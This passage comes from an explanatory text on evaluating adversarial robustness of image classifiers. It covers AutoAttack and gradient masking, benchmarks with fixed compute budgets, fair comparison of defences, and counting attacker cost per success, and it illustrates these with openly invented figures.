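On unusual defences the loss can be large. One model had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box component, did much better on this model than the gradient attacks, which is a common sign of gradient masking. They restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the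 gradient attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found in a separate column, so it shows stronger results while keeping the standard test comparable across models.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. In the invented case, an attack with AutoAttack's budget would probably have left the classifier with 55% to 68% accuracy at 8/255. The developer's existence claim would have passed, and a reader would have had no hint of the 31% figure.

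A fixed budget can also distort comparisons between attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, stopping each after 2,000 forward and backward passes, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. It scored each attack by how close its curve of accuracy against ε came to the best result from all the attacks together, which counts as 100%. Because every implementation had the same limit, the comparison could show that some differences came from the software. One attack scored 90.9% in its inventors' version but 26% in a popular library's version, which by default restarted it from five random points instead of one. The extra restarts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller changes. With no limit, they could only have helped. A ranking under a limit of 2,000 passes is therefore a poor guide to which attack to run for a month.

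Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, offer a newer benchmark that lets the evaluator choose a set of attacks using 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue later without wasting them. They scored the sets in much the same way as AttackBench, on 13 defences that they hadn't used to select the attacks. At 12,000 passes, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences for ℓ2 changes and on 10 for ℓ∞ changes, although every difference for ℓ∞ was less than one percentage point.

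These scores of around 99% mean only that the selected attacks came close to the best result from a larger pool, whose runs also all stopped after 1,000 passes. If a defence's adversarial examples take 10⁷ evaluations to find, the whole pool may miss them and the score will still be 99%. The main advantage over AutoAttack is that the evaluator can see whether accuracy changes between 4,000 and 12,000 passes and continue if it does.

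### Comparing two defences

A fair comparison holds something equal, and that choice can determine which defense does better. The next table, again with invented figures, compares ordinary adversarial training with a method that adds a cleaning stage to an adversarially trained network. One unit of attack is the computation needed for one gradient evaluation on the small network.

| Defence | Relative cost of a pass | Accuracy after 10⁴ units of attack | After 10⁶ units |
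|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adversarial training only | 1 | 55% | 54% |
| Small network with a cleaning stage | 10 | 61% | 52% |
| Larger network, adversarial training only | 10 | 65% | 63% |

With the attacker's computation fixed at 10⁴ units, the cleaning stage adds six points to the small network's accuracy, but the defender needs ten times as much computation for every answer. A defender with that much computation could instead use the larger network, which keeps 65% accuracy. When the attacker's computation and the defender's computation are both held equal across the two methods, adversarial training alone is four points more accurate, so the ranking reverses.

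In the column for 10⁶ units, the cleaning stage does worse than the small network without it. An attacker with 10⁴ units can run only 1,000 gradient evaluations against the cleaning stage, too few to find most of the adversarial examples that exist. As with Bakiskan and colleagues' equal budgets, comparing defences at equal attacker computation shows what an attacker with that budget can achieve, not which defence is more robust.

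The defender's reported computation should include training as well as the computation used per answer. Otherwise, readers could credit extra reasoning for a gain that, as McDonald and colleagues argue, depends on adversarial training.

The comparison also needs more than one ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. But for ℓ∞ changes, they found only one pair of defences whose curves crossed above the usual budget of 8/255, so a ranking at that budget may often hold at larger ones too.

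### Common errors

| Error | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The defender adds a compute limit after the attack | The original paper has no limit, and the new one is just below what the successful attack used | Judge the original claim, then test the new one separately |
| The evaluator writes "not broken" for "not broken within this budget" | The sentence contains no budget | "Not broken with up to 10⁷ gradient evaluations per picture" |
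| The evaluator attacks two defences with different attacks | Each defence has results for attacks that the other never faced | Run all the attacks on both, adapt them to each, and keep the best result for each picture |
| The evaluator averages costs over successes only | The average is far below the limit, although many searches ran all the way to it | Divide the cost of all attempts by the number of successes |

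Averaging only over successful searches can make an attack look many times cheaper than it is. *TRACE* (2026), which tests attacks on language models, avoids this by counting failed attempts too. In the invented case, with ε at 8/255 and a limit of 10⁵ evaluations, the attack succeeded on 350 of the 900 pictures. Suppose the successful searches took 10,000 evaluations on average, or about half a cent each, while the 550 failed ones used all 100,000. In total, the attacker used 58.5 million evaluations to get 350 successes, which is about 167,000 evaluations or 8.8 cents per success.

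The cost per success depends on when the attacker gives up. The spammer who earns just under five cents a picture would lose money at 8.8 cents per success, but would make a profit by stopping after 1,000 evaluations. The report should therefore give the cost per success at every limit tested. *TRACE* also divides this cost by the same figure for the undefended model, which shows how much the defence raises the attacker's cost.
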